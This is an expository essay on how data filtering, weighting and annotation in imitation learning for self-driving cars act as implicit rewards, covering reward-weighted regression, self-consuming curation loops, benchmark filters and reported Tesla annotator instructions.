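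A filter on outcomes barely discourages an action that rarely ends badly, because the action's weight is averaged over its outcomes. Suppose engineers delete every trip with a near miss, and 1 in 50 squeezes past a cyclist ends in a near miss, while waiting and wide passes never do. The filter keeps 98% of the squeezes, so the weight on squeezing is 0.98 and the implicit reward is −0.02 nats. If a plain clone would squeeze past 10% of the time, a clone trained on the filtered trips does so 9.8% of the time. Each near miss got an infinite penalty, but the policy still copies the drivers who squeezed past without one. Deleting every squeeze works, but then somebody has to decide that squeezing is bad even when no near miss follows.

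Exponential weights have a related problem. Suppose one manoeuvre always earns its trip a score of 0, while another earns 3 or −3 with equal chance. Both average 0, but with weights of $e^{\text{score}}$ the safe manoeuvre gets a weight of 1 and the gamble gets an average weight of $(20.1 + 0.05)/2 \approx 10$, which raises the clone's log-odds of choosing the gamble by 2.3 nats. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that passing rewards through an increasing function, often an exponential, can change which policy is optimal, contrary to an earlier claim in the literature.

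### Where the identity comes from

The link between weights and rewards is much older than the dispute over driving data. Štrupl and colleagues trace it to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997, and to the *reward-weighted regression* of Peters and Schaal in 2007. The method works in rounds. A policy acts, the program records the return (the total discounted reward) that followed each action, and supervised learning fits a new policy to the recorded actions with the returns as weights. Štrupl and colleagues prove that one round gives

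$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)\,\pi_n(a \mid s)}{V^{\pi_n}(s)},$$

where $Q$ is the average return after taking $a$ in $s$, and $V$ is the average over all the policy's actions there. This is the formula for $\pi^*$ again, with $Q$ as the weight and $V$ as the total. The rewards have to be positive so that the weights are. They also prove that repeated rounds reach the best possible policy, provided that no network has to approximate anything.

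Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from a reward and derive the weights. They look for the policy that improves most on the policy $\mu$ behind the data, subject to a limit on the average KL divergence from $\mu$. The solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mu(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

The *advantage* $A$ is the return after action $a$ minus the average return in that situation, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from $\mu$. Matching the two formulas gives $\log w = A/\beta$. The critics of curated driving data use this equation to recover the reward from the weights.

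Roboticists put rewards directly into policies by using them to weight demonstrations. *SARM* (2025), a method for long manipulation tasks such as folding T-shirts, uses a learned model to score task progress and weights each stretch of a demonstration between 0 and 1 according to the progress made in it. *TOPReward* (2026) also turns progress scores into weights. It tested this on six real tasks, with 50 possibly flawed demonstrations of each, and the policy cloned with weights completed more subtasks than the one cloned without them on all six. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only ten trials per task.

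Some papers describe the filter as the limit of exponential weights. *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) states that for small enough $\beta$ the method becomes cloning on the actions with positive advantage. This is true only if the weights are capped. Without a cap, a small $\beta$ makes the best action's weight far larger than all the others, even those of actions nearly as good, and the policy ends up with a single action in each situation. The cap gives every action with positive advantage the same weight, as a filter does.

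### Finite data and limited networks

The proof assumes unlimited recordings and a network that can represent any policy. Neither assumption holds in practice, and the stop sign example shows how much this can matter.

If 5,000 of a million recorded approaches to the stop sign end in a full stop, weighting those 5,000 by 3,781 makes them dominate the loss but adds no new examples. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives about 5,500 approaches. With training batches of 256, more than a quarter of the batches contain no full stop, and in the others, usually one or two recordings have several thousand times the influence of the rest. Grigsby and Qi met a milder form of this problem in simulated control tasks. Their learned estimate of the advantage was negative for more than half of the data, and sometimes for 90% of it, so a filter left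 little of each batch to learn from. Sampling the promising examples more often let them learn good policies from data in which expert actions were outnumbered by nearly 65 to 1, though the stop sign's ratio would be 199 to 1.

Very large weights can also destabilise training, so Peng and colleagues capped them. If a carmaker's programmer set the cap at 100, the stop-sign weight would fall from 3,781 to 100, and the car would stop fully 33% of the time instead of 95%. The programmer would have changed how the car treats a traffic law while trying to fix a numerical problem. Changing $\beta$ has a similar effect, because it scales every implicit reward. Grigsby and Qi compared nine reasonable combinations of $\beta$ and a method for keeping the weights in range. On one simulated walking task, scores ranged from 639 to 4,509, and the best settings for one task were often not the best for another.

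A network that can't represent $\pi^*$ introduces a different kind of error, because training then finds the closest policy the network can represent. If the network doesn't distinguish stop signs well from yield signs, a heavy weight on full stops might also make the car halt at yield signs, where nobody applied any weight. The implicit reward would then differ from $\log w$, and the engineers would discover the difference when they drove the car.

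### What the weights leave undetermined

Multiplying all the weights in one situation by the same number multiplies $Z(s)$ by that number too, so the policy stays the same. The rewards $\log w(s,a)$ and $\log w(s,a) + c(s)$ therefore give the same policy for any function $c$ of the situation alone. The 8.2 nats at the stop sign are a difference in reward between two actions. They do not measure whether being at a stop sign is good or bad, so a navigation program could not use the implicit reward to choose between a route with six stop signs and a longer one with none.

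This also answers the doubt about premise (1). A trigger that collects a hundred times more school-bus scenes, whatever the driver did in them, applies a factor that depends only on the situation, so in the ideal case its implicit reward is zero. With a real network it still has an effect, because training fits the situations with more weight in the loss more closely and may neglect others. Peng and colleagues found a practical sign of this when they subtracted the situation's average return before computing the weights. The subtraction would make no difference in the ideal case, but it greatly improved their results. Collecting more school-bus scenes therefore makes the car better at copying what people do near school buses, but does not by itself favour one response over another.

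Weights also leave the value of actions that no driver took undetermined, because zero times any weight is zero. The unit of the reward is arbitrary too, because the reward $\beta \log w$ with a penalty of $\beta$ per nat gives the same policy for every positive $\beta$. Converting the 8.2 nats into seconds of delay or metres of clearance therefore requires a further assumption. Someone who writes a reward by hand has to set such exchange rates, though they may set them badly.

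### Curation over several rounds

So far the weights have applied once, to human driving. Applying them repeatedly to the model's own output has a much larger effect. Suppose each round gives full stops a modest weight of 10 and trains the next policy only on recordings of the current one. The odds of a full stop start at 1 to 199 and grow tenfold each round, so the share of full stops rises from 0.5% to 4.8% after one round, 33% after two, 83% after three and 98% after four.

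Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study this loop for models that generate images. Their starting point is websites where a user types a request, sees four pictures and picks one, after which the picked pictures end up in a training set. In their model, a person sees $K$ samples and picks sample $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is a hidden reward that describes the person's taste. The next model trains on the picks. Their Lemma 2.1 states that as $K$ grows, the next distribution approaches

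$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\!\left[e^{r}\right]},$$

which is the weighted clone with $w = e^{r}$. The people who pick never write down $r$, and the training program never sees it or the rejected pictures.

After $t$ rounds the weights have multiplied to $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this matches the result of preference training, the usual way to tune language models with human feedback. Engineers fit a reward to people's comparisons of outputs, then maximise it minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the initial model. The solution is the initial model times $e^{r/\beta}$, so $t$ rounds of curation match preference training with $\beta = 1/t$. In preference training, an engineer chooses $\beta$, which limits how far the model may move. In the curation loop, $\beta$ falls to a half, a third and a quarter with each further round, and may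 reach a value that nobody chose.

A small $K$ slows this down slightly, because no round can make an outcome more than $K$ times as common. If a curator looks at four of the model's approaches to a stop sign in each round and picks a full stop whenever there is one, the share of full stops rises from 0.5% to 2%, 8%, 27%, 72% and then 99% over five rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the loop ends with only the highest-reward outputs. Each round raises the average of $e^{r}$ by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^{r}$, so the model improves as long as its outputs differ in reward. Eventually the average reaches the highest level present at the start and the variance falls to zero. (At the stop sign the variance first rises, because the car goes from nearly always rolling through to sometimes stopping.) The remaining outputs keep their original relative proportions,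 and everything the curators liked slightly less disappears. After enough rounds, a mild preference for brisk passes over patient ones would leave no patient passes.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images and the curation kept 2,500. When the reward was a separate classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model, as expected, collapsed towards producing only aeroplanes over ten rounds. In another experiment the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it picked. Nobody chose a class to favour, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares drifted further apart over the rounds.

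The second experiment is more worrying for driving, where a quality score might rate certain behaviour higher for reasons its designers did not notice. The analogy is limited, though, because an image model of this kind does not respond to a situation, so a shift towards aeroplanes changes what it does. A driving filter that keeps too many sunny suburbs mostly changes the mix of situations, which in the ideal case does not affect what the policy does in each one. The remaining bias is between actions in the same situation, for instance when a smoothness score ranks rolling through a stop sign above braking for it.

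Fresh human data limits the drift. When the experiment mixed two parts real images with one part curated output, the class shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues prove a bound for small curated shares. If 10% of each round's data is the model's output, picked best-of-four, and the rest is human, no behaviour ever becomes more than 1.5 times as common as it is among people, so full stops would never pass 0.75%. This bound does not apply with very many candidates, but human data still has a strong effect. At a weight of 10 per round, full stops settle at about 45% if half of the data is human and at about 2.5% if nine tenths of it is.

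### Curators who disagree

Companies rarely have a single curator with consistent tastes. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) add variation between people and random noise within each person's choices. The loop still converges, but it then maximises the average of the exponentiated preferences, which gives strong preferences extra influence. If nine graders mildly dislike a manoeuvre, rating it −0.2, and a tenth likes it a lot, rating it 2, the average of $e^{r}$ is about 1.5. The manoeuvre then becomes more common relative to one that everybody is indifferent to, for which the average is 1.

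Zhao and colleagues also show that, without fresh reference data, a small change in the reward can lead to a very different final model. Two manoeuvres with the same reward keep their original proportions, but if one gains 0.1 nats, its frequency relative to the other grows about 150-fold over 50 rounds. A sufficient condition for preventing this instability is a reference share above $1 - 1/K$, which is 75% when the curator chooses among four candidates.

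Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, suppose that a rival company pays some users to pick badly. They prove that the model keeps improving for the real users if the hostile picks correlate positively with the real preferences. If the correlation is negative, this guarantee is lost, and adding real data does not restore it by itself. A carmaker may have the same problem if two of its own teams want different things. Suppose that four fifths of the curation favours full stops by a factor of 10 and one fifth, for comfort, favours rolling by the same factor. The loop then settles at full stops 87% of the time, a rate neither team asked for.

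### Whether a driving fleet is such a loop

The weights compound across rounds only when a policy's own driving becomes the base data for the next policy. If a company trains every new version on human driving with the same filter, the base distribution stays $\mu$, the weights apply once per version, and the tenth version has the same implicit reward as the first.

Small filtering biases can compound when a fleet trains on its own software's driving. Cars with FSD engaged also produce recordings, and a company might keep only those in which the supervising driver did not intervene. This filter weights each action by the probability that a supervisor lets it pass. Suppose a car already stops fully 95% of the time, and supervisors let 99% of its rolling stops pass but only 95% of its full stops, because some get impatient and press the accelerator. The log pass rates differ by 0.04 nats, too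 little for anyone to notice in one round of training. If each version trained only on the previous version's filtered recordings, the car would stop fully 89% of the time after 20 rounds. The size of this effect in a real fleet depends on the share of software-driven recordings in its training data and on how many versions have inherited them.

Training in simulation is closer to reward-weighted regression, because each update starts from the current policy. But simulator scores like the collision checks Elluswamy described are already written as rewards, so nobody has to infer them from the data.

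Adding human recordings keeps all of these loops close to human driving, which is a safeguard only where people drive well. If Elluswamy's figure does describe individual stops, every batch of unfiltered human data makes the car more likely to go back to rolling through stop signs.

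## Which choices about data are value judgements

Collecting more school-bus scenes and deleting close passes of cyclists are both curation, but only the second would change how an ideal learner drives, meaning one with unlimited recordings and a network that can represent any policy. This suggests treating a data choice as a value judgement if it changes how often the ideal learner would take some action in a given situation, and as neutral otherwise. By the weighted-cloning identity, a choice does this when it gives different weights to two actions that drivers took in the same situation.

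The test does not depend on engineers' motives, which is useful because engineers often describe value-laden choices as cleaning. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for driving policies built from recorded human driving, has one neutral filter and one value-laden filter. Both use the same written score, which runs from 0 to 1, with a cutoff of 0.8. The first filter removes easy scenes, where a simulated car that keeps its speed and heading for four seconds scores above 0.8. This filter is neutral because it does not depend on what the recorded driver did.

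The second filter removes scenes in which the human driver scores below 0.8. Its stated purposes are to ensure that an acceptable solution exists and to remove annotation errors, such as badly placed boxes around other cars. But two drivers in the same situation can get different scores. A collision or leaving the road sets the score to zero. Otherwise it is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (5) and comfort (2). A scene is therefore removed if the driver fails only the time-to-collision check, by following too closely (7/12, or 0.58), but kept if the driver fails only the comfort check (10/12, or 0.83).

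*NAVSIM* defends these weights by noting that the top three entries in its 2024 competition kept their ranks when all the weights were equal. This comparison tests the ranking but not the filter. With equal weights, the driver who fails only the comfort check would score 0.67, and the filter would delete the scene. The cutoff can also change "based on the desired filtered dataset size", so a standard for acceptable human driving may depend on how much data a lab wants to store.

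The description of a filter may not match the data. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, rescored the human drivers in the 103,288 released training scenes and found 20 who scored zero because of a collision, all of whom the filter as described would have removed.

### Cleaning, thinning and adding

Dropping corrupted sensor frames is neutral as long as the corruption is unrelated to what the driver did. But if hard braking shakes the camera, a filter for blurred frames also removes some of the hard braking from the data.

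Many filters also look for errors in the driver's path instead of the sensor. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026), a dataset of first-person driving video, drops paths that deviate significantly from "typical driving patterns" because a sensor or annotation error could explain them, but a driver swerving around a dog could also produce such a path. The same filter drops samples with almost no motion because they teach a model little about trajectories. When drivers are stuck behind a stopped delivery van, this removes those who waited and keeps those who pulled out. The filter logs the reason for each rejection, so someone could go back and count the swerves it dropped.

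Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, a driving system from the Korean university KAIST, similarly remove clips in which the car leaves the annotated drivable area. Their map labels come from an automatic process, so the map is probably wrong in most of these clips. But the filter would also remove a clip of a driver who mounted the verge to let an ambulance through.

Removing duplicates can change a clone's behaviour, because the clone learns how often people do each thing from how often it appears in the data. Of the drivers behind the cyclist, 60% waited, 30% swung wide and 10% squeezed past. If a program keeps only one copy of each distinct combination of situation and action, one example of each action remains, and the clone squeezes past a third of the time. Only accidental copies, such as the same drive stored in two datasets, are safe to delete.

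Milder versions have a smaller effect. In *Are All Data Necessary?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep the recordings that add most to the variety of paths driven. If this method cut 100 cyclist recordings to 60, it would leave about 25 waits, 25 wide passes and all 10 squeezes, so the clone would squeeze past one cyclist in six instead of one in ten. On their benchmark, cutting 40% of the data did not lower the overall score (84.5, against 84.2 with all the data), and they found that the method tends to keep rare, safety-critical paths. But a path may be rare because it is a clever response to an emergency or because most drivers think it is a bad choice.

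Filling gaps in the data has the same problem when engineers define the gaps by what the driver did. Lim and colleagues sort clips into 240 cells by acceleration, turning and nearby objects, then add clips to the cells that have few. Acceleration and turning describe the car's own motion, so if hard-braking clips are scarce, the method adds more hard braking. Adding night driving is neutral because darkness is part of the situation, unless the extra recordings come from different people. A company's test drivers, for example, may take the same dark bend more slowly than owners do.

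### Choosing among drivers

Removing drunk drivers from the data is clearly a value judgement by this test, since they weave and brake late in situations where sober drivers do not. Hardly anyone would object, but the choice still reflects a value, even if everybody shares it. Drunk drivers are also hard to identify, because a car's recordings contain no breath test. An engineer would have to infer drunkenness from weaving, and the filter would also remove people who were tired, texting or steering around potholes.

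The test needs an amendment. Giving a situation zero weight is not neutral if the car can still get into it, because the ideal learner then has nothing to copy. Deleting every frame in which a car exceeds the speed limit is an example. A policy usually receives the car's own speed as part of the situation, so this filter looks neutral because it removes situations without changing the actions in the remaining ones. However, the data still contains drivers who press the accelerator at exactly 65 mph in a 65 mph zone. The clone copies them, reaches 66 mph, and has no recordings of what anybody did there. The amendment also applies to the easy scenes that *NAVSIM* drops. Deleting speeders' whole trips, on the other hand, does change what the clone learns to do at 65 mph.

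Keeping only smooth drivers is a strong preference presented as a quality check. Robotics researchers often treat smoothness this way. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks robot demonstrations by a single score, discards the worst fraction, and includes jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) among the rival scores. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) notes the lack of a controlled comparison testing whether such signals find the demonstrations that harm a policy or just those that look unusual. According to its subtitle, scores based on actions alone miss the structural defects that do the damage. On the road, scoring by jerk would rank a driver who brakes hard for a child below one who never saw the child.

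A filter that keeps only crash-free trips removes the others regardless of who caused the crash. If drivers who stop for a yellow light get hit from behind more often than those who run it, the filter slightly favours running yellows. *NAVSIM* avoids some of this by ignoring certain collisions, such as those where the car was standing still, but that requires a judgement about fault.

Demonstrations can also differ in ways that affect the trained policy but don't show up in the crash record. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) trained policies on an expert program's driving in a simulator and found that the expert's style strongly affected the results. According to Guo and colleagues, changing how the expert braked for pedestrians cut the trained policies' pedestrian collisions to about a quarter, although the expert's own collision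 rate did not change. A filter that only removed crashes would not have distinguished the two styles.

### School zones and motorways

Real networks are not ideal learners, so a weight on situations alone can matter a great deal for them. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues trace this to a result Shimodaira published in 2000 about models too simple to represent the true function, and prove a similar result for a family of much more flexible models.

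Suppose a driving policy has only one adjustable number, the car's speed relative to the posted limit. Drivers average 10% below the limit in school zones and 10% above it on motorways, and school zones make up 1% of the recordings. Training minimises the squared error, and an engineer can give the school-zone recordings extra weight.

| Weight on school-zone recordings | Speed in a 20 mph school zone | Speed on a 70 mph motorway |
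|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 mph | 76.9 mph |
| 99 | 20.0 mph | 70.0 mph |
| 891 | 18.4 mph | 64.4 mph |
| Any weight, ideal learner | 18.0 mph | 77.0 mph |

The ideal learner copies the drivers in both places at every weight. The small policy must make an error somewhere, and the weight determines whether that error affects the children or the motorists. No row is obviously right, since a car going 64 mph among others going 77 mph is also a hazard.

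Large networks are somewhere between these two. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class over the other by as much as 256 to 1. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but the effect faded as the networks learned to fit every training image. A penalty on large network parameters, added for other reasons, restored part of the effect.

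This also complicates the test. Byrd and Lipton applied their weights to the labels, which correspond to actions in driving, and even the effect of those weights faded. No two camera recordings are identical, so a large enough network could in principle memorise what the driver did in each one and never treat two recordings as the same situation. The test therefore depends on which recordings the network treats as alike. Driving data may be harder to memorise than photographs of cats, because many situations allow several safe actions.

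In practice the mix of situations still seems to matter. Liu and colleagues shrank their network from 4.1 million parameters to 300,000 so that differences in the data would show. But *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) reports that Bronstein and colleagues trained a planner on only the 10% of scenarios selected by a difficulty predictor, and that it matched one trained on all of them and had significantly fewer collisions.

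Mobileye, which criticised Tesla's data curation, has built a system for this kind of weighting. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) analyse a simple network in which common situations have several right answers, and show that a situation ten times rarer needs about a hundred times as many training steps. *Driving The Long Tail* (2026) describes their remedy, which is to minimise the error on the worst scenario instead of the average error. An AI agent called Meteor proposes a description of a failure, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", checks that the model fails on many variations of it, and feeds those variations back into training.

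An ideal learner would not need extra weight on rare scenarios. For a real network, adding that weight reflects the view that a person lying in the road should not count for less just because few cars ever meet one. This is a good view, but it is a value judgement, and Meteor gives no extra weight to scenarios it cannot describe.

Every method makes some errors, and deciding which errors matter more takes a value judgement. Philosophers of science call this general problem *inductive risk*. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) lists it as one of two sources of value judgements in training data, alongside practical decisions about what to include. Inductive risk arises even in removing corrupted frames. A strict detector throws out good frames filmed in heavy rain, and a lenient one lets bad frames in, so its setting affects how well a limited network drives in the rain. *Making Intelligence*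 (2022) describes a fallback for people who want science to be value-free, in which scientists rely only on values that help them reach the truth. Dropping corrupted frames would probably qualify in the ideal case, but choosing how strict to make the detector would not.

### Does an implicit reward prove anything?

One objection to talk of implicit rewards is that any policy is optimal for some reward. If a car gets one point whenever it does what a given policy would do, that policy is optimal. For a policy π that mixes its actions, the reward $\log(\pi/\mu)$ does the same when combined with a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy μ. Even a car that drifts left because of a loose bolt is optimal for a reward that favors drifting left. If every policy has an implicit reward, finding one in a dataset proves nothing about engineers' values.

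The objection is correct, and it greatly weakens premise (2) of the critics' argument. The mathematics gives the size and direction of a preference, but it doesn't show whether anybody holds it. That leaves premise (3). For any data choice, we should ask who chose the criterion and whether they could have chosen otherwise. For example, somebody chose to delete passes closer than one metre and could have set the limit at 1.5 metres, whereas nobody chose the loose bolt.

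The later version of *NAVSIM*'s score forgives a violation if the human driver committed it too, because a driver who leaves the lane may have had a good reason. Its designers warned that this rule could hide important failures. They meant it for scoring one trajectory, but a program that writes training labels for a system called GTRS applies it to 16,384 candidate trajectories per scene. If the human failed a check, the program marks every candidate as passing that check.

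Guo and colleagues found that this erased a distinction between candidates in 10.9% of the training scenes, mostly for lane keeping. In the median scene where the rule waived lane-keeping failures, 14,391 candidates had been failing. They then continued training the released model for 300 steps, with and without the rule. Without it, lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points on the test scenes where the rule applied, but the car's successive plans became less consistent.

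Somebody could have chosen otherwise here, for instance by leaving the lane-keeping check out of those scenes instead of declaring that every candidate passed. But it's not clear that anyone chose the effect on training. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) proposes tracing the history of datasets to find out whose values shaped them. The GTRS labels show why such a history is useful, since someone wrote the rule for a reason that had little to do with its eventual effect.

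### Uncurated recordings

The opposite objection is that critics of curation compare it with a neutral dataset that doesn't exist. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that all data sources are biased in some way and that curation cannot make a model value-free. A carmaker's recordings, for example, come from the people who bought its cars, on the roads where they live. A policy cloned from these recordings without curation has an implicit reward of zero relative to those drivers, but that doesn't mean it has no values.

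The test separates the two parts of this bias. Where owners drive affects only the mix of situations in the data. Correcting that mix removes an error, because it helps a limited network with neglected places and leaves the ideal policy unchanged. Choosing which places to favour still raises the school-zone problem, though. NVIDIA's *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) added extra frames of curved road to its training data "to remove a bias towards driving straight". That description is fair, because the extra frames did not change how people steer round a curve.

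The recorded actions depend on who the owners are. Suppose that 10% of the owners' passes of cyclists are squeezes, compared with 6% of passes by all licensed drivers. Reweighting the recordings to match licensed drivers lowers the clone's rate to 6%. An engineer who instead weights drivers by how much they drive might get 8%. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) shows that "representative" can mean typical, proportionate to a population, or inclusive of everyone. Each meaning gives the engineer a different target.

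Correcting for who buys the car adds a value, in the sense that somebody has to pick which population the car should imitate. Once somebody has noticed the problem, leaving the data alone and keeping the owners' 10% is also a decision. The correction removes an error only if the company has already said whom the car is supposed to drive like.

Whichever drivers are chosen, the car will affect people who are not among them. The data records what drivers did around cyclists, for example, so it reflects cyclists' wishes only as far as those drivers respected them.

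### Where a criterion can come from

A criterion for choosing which drivers to imitate can come from the law, engineers' taste or the measured preferences of road users, and these sources differ mainly in who can dispute the criterion.

A filter that keeps only full stops at stop signs takes its criterion from the law, which anyone can look up and voters can in principle change. An engineer who applies it makes only a narrow choice. But the law leaves much undecided, even in ordinary traffic. Basl and Behrends note in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the question of how to program cars for accidents has dominated the ethics debate. In The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, a philosopher working with engineers at Stanford describes his surprise that their lab meetings dealt with how a car should approach a crosswalk.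 The law may require the car to yield, but it does not specify how early to slow down, and that affects whether the pedestrian feels safe, how long the passenger waits and what the driver behind does.

Engineers usually fill such gaps with their own taste, often by setting a threshold. Lim and colleagues count braking harder than 4 m/s² as hard braking, and set their thresholds by looking at clips. That is a sensible way to sort recordings, but it would be a poor way to decide how hard a car should brake for other people. In SAE Media's *Tuning-Up AI's 'Understanding' to Make Safer ADAS, AVs*, Daniel Langkilde, who runs the data company Kognic, calls the work "programming with data instead of programming with code" and says "there is no single way to drive". Together, these remarks come close to the critics' position, even though his company sells the tools.

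Measuring people's preferences would take at least part of the decision away from engineers. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) proposes that designers write down the priorities of the people affected, together with the conditions under which they apply. For example, punctuality might matter more than saving energy on the way to a meeting but not on a leisure trip. When values have no settled order, the car could ask the passenger.

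Carmakers would still have to decide whom to ask and how to use the answers. Suppose 80% of passengers accept a squeeze past a cyclist with half a metre to spare, but only 30% of cyclists do. If engineers weight squeezing by the share who accept it and leave the other actions at 1, the clone's rate of squeezing falls from 10% to 8.2% with the passengers' answers and to 3.2% with the cyclists'. If they instead delete every action that a majority rejects, the rate stays at 10% with the passengers' answers and falls to zero with the cyclists'.

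## Labels, ratings and the instructions given to annotators

Passengers' and cyclists' opinions about a close pass can be used to train a car only after someone attaches them to recordings, and companies pay annotators to do this. An annotator can mark what is in the scene, such as a bicycle or a stop sign (a *scene label*), how well the driver handled it (a *grade*), or which of several manoeuvres is best for the same scene (a *comparison*).

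### How a label reaches the policy

Scene labels affect what the policy can distinguish. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes a neural network that plans the car's path from a representation of its surroundings, built from a map and the output of perception software. (A thin layer of rules guarantees a few behaviours, such as stopping a minimum distance from a red light.) A planner like this can react to a sign only if the sign is in that representation, and perception software usually learns to detect signs from examples that annotators have marked.

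Suppose that drivers who want to turn right at a red light do so 80% of the time where the turn is legal and 10% of the time where a "No Turn on Red" sign forbids it, and that one such junction in five has the sign. If annotators mark the signs, a clone copies both habits. If they leave the signs unmarked, the planner cannot distinguish the junctions, and across all of them drivers turned

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 66\%$$

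of the time. The clone therefore turns illegally at two thirds of the signed junctions. Nobody deleted a recording or changed a weight, but at those junctions the omission has the same effect as a reward of 2.9 nats for breaking the law. The derivation that turned weights into rewards misses this, because it takes the situation $s$ as given, and scene labels help determine what $s$ contains.

The effect may be weaker in a network like Tesla's, which takes in camera video directly and could learn about an unlabeled sign from how people drive near it. Missing labels would still matter when Tesla sorts its data, because a program that searches for illegal turns needs the signs' locations.

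Annotators' grades determine which demonstrations the policy trains on, or how much weight each one gets. *Cars that learn from humans*, a passage from Isaacson's biography of Musk, reports that many of Tesla's graders worked in Buffalo, New York, and that Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do". Passengers rate Uber drivers, so this criterion reflects their opinions and leaves out those of cyclists. A driver who squeezes past a cyclist may well get five stars if the ride is smooth and arrives early.

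*StyleDrive* (2025), a benchmark for driving styles, uses a program with hand-written rules to classify recordings by features such as sideways speed, sideways acceleration and the threat from a car behind. The thresholds come from how drivers in the data behave in each type of scene, and experts then adjust them. The program therefore compares each driver with the others in the dataset, so if most of them tailgate, tailgating may count as normal.

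Comparisons usually affect the policy through a reward that engineers fit to people's choices. Under the choice model that Ferbach and colleagues used for pictures, if 80% of raters prefer the wide pass to the squeeze, the wide pass has a reward $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4$ nats higher. If 99% prefer it, the difference is 4.6 nats. Because the difference depends only on what share of people have a preference, a slight preference that nearly everybody has produces a larger difference than a strong one held by four in five people, even if those who disagree include the cyclist.

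### What Tesla's annotators describe

Most of what the public knows about Tesla's instructions comes from people who worked there. In September 2024 Business Insider published an account based on interviews with 17 current and former members of the company's annotation team. According to the summary in *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024), the team worked at sites in Buffalo, Palo Alto and Draper, Utah, and reviewed one 30-second clip at a time for $20 an hour.

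Seven workers said Tesla sometimes took a relaxed view of road rules, according to the extract in Quartz. Some recalled instructions to "ignore" signs that forbid U-turns or right turns at a red light, so the car would not learn from their work to follow those signs. One former worker described "a driver-first mentality" and thought the aim was a car that drives like a person instead of a rule-following robot. Another, quoted in *Tesla insider says working for Elon Musk's Autopilot-training team is like being part of ‘dystopian company’*, said the instruction made colleagues uncomfortable. Managers sometimes listened to their objections and sometimes told them, in effect, to mind their own business. Tesla did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

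If the accounts are accurate, they describe a real case of the unmarked sign, in which somebody at Tesla apparently decided that drivers' habits should prevail over the sign. The opposite happened at stop signs, where a regulator made Tesla train the car to follow the law more closely than its drivers do.

The instruction to "ignore" turn signs could have an innocent meaning. A project about lane lines would have no use for them, and some signs apply only at certain hours. The worker who explained the instruction's purpose was guessing ("I think the idea is"). The accounts are testimony about instructions, and none gives figures for how often Teslas turned at such signs before and after.

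The working conditions may also have affected the labels. Four workers told Business Insider that a program set the time they should spend on each clip, and that people who regularly took longer could expect poor performance reviews. Annotators also had to log between five and seven and a half hours of tracked activity in the labelling software, depending on their level. Somebody in a hurry is more likely to grade by a simple rule than to consider whether an unusual manoeuvre was justified.

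An earlier Business Insider report, from July 2024, drew on more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one of them anonymous. According to Electrek (2024), they claimed that clips from Musk's own cars received meticulous scrutiny and that data from well-known drivers such as YouTubers received "VIP" treatment. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* adds that managers told annotators to prioritise flaws that these drivers had run into.

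Adding more footage of Musk's routes is neutral for an ideal learner under the test for value-laden choices, but a real network would probably drive better on his roads than on other people's. Anyone who judged the software by influencers' videos would then overrate it.

Reuters published a third account in May 2026, which Carrier Management carries in full. It interviewed nine former labellers and one former self-driving engineer. Five of the former employees said that clips from cars using FSD regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others higher up treated this as a low-priority problem. Four said that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project concerned railway crossings, after reports that FSD had failed to stop at them. Another began with a video in which light reflected off a passenger's watch had blinded one of the car's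 cameras. Five former labellers said that priorities shifted with directives from Musk and engineers.

Giving a fault low priority can set a value even when annotators get no instruction about how to drive. If they have a project for railway crossings and none for speeding, the network gets extra examples of good behaviour at crossings but keeps copying drivers who speed. When projects follow the news, the public has some influence, but only over faults that somebody films or reports.

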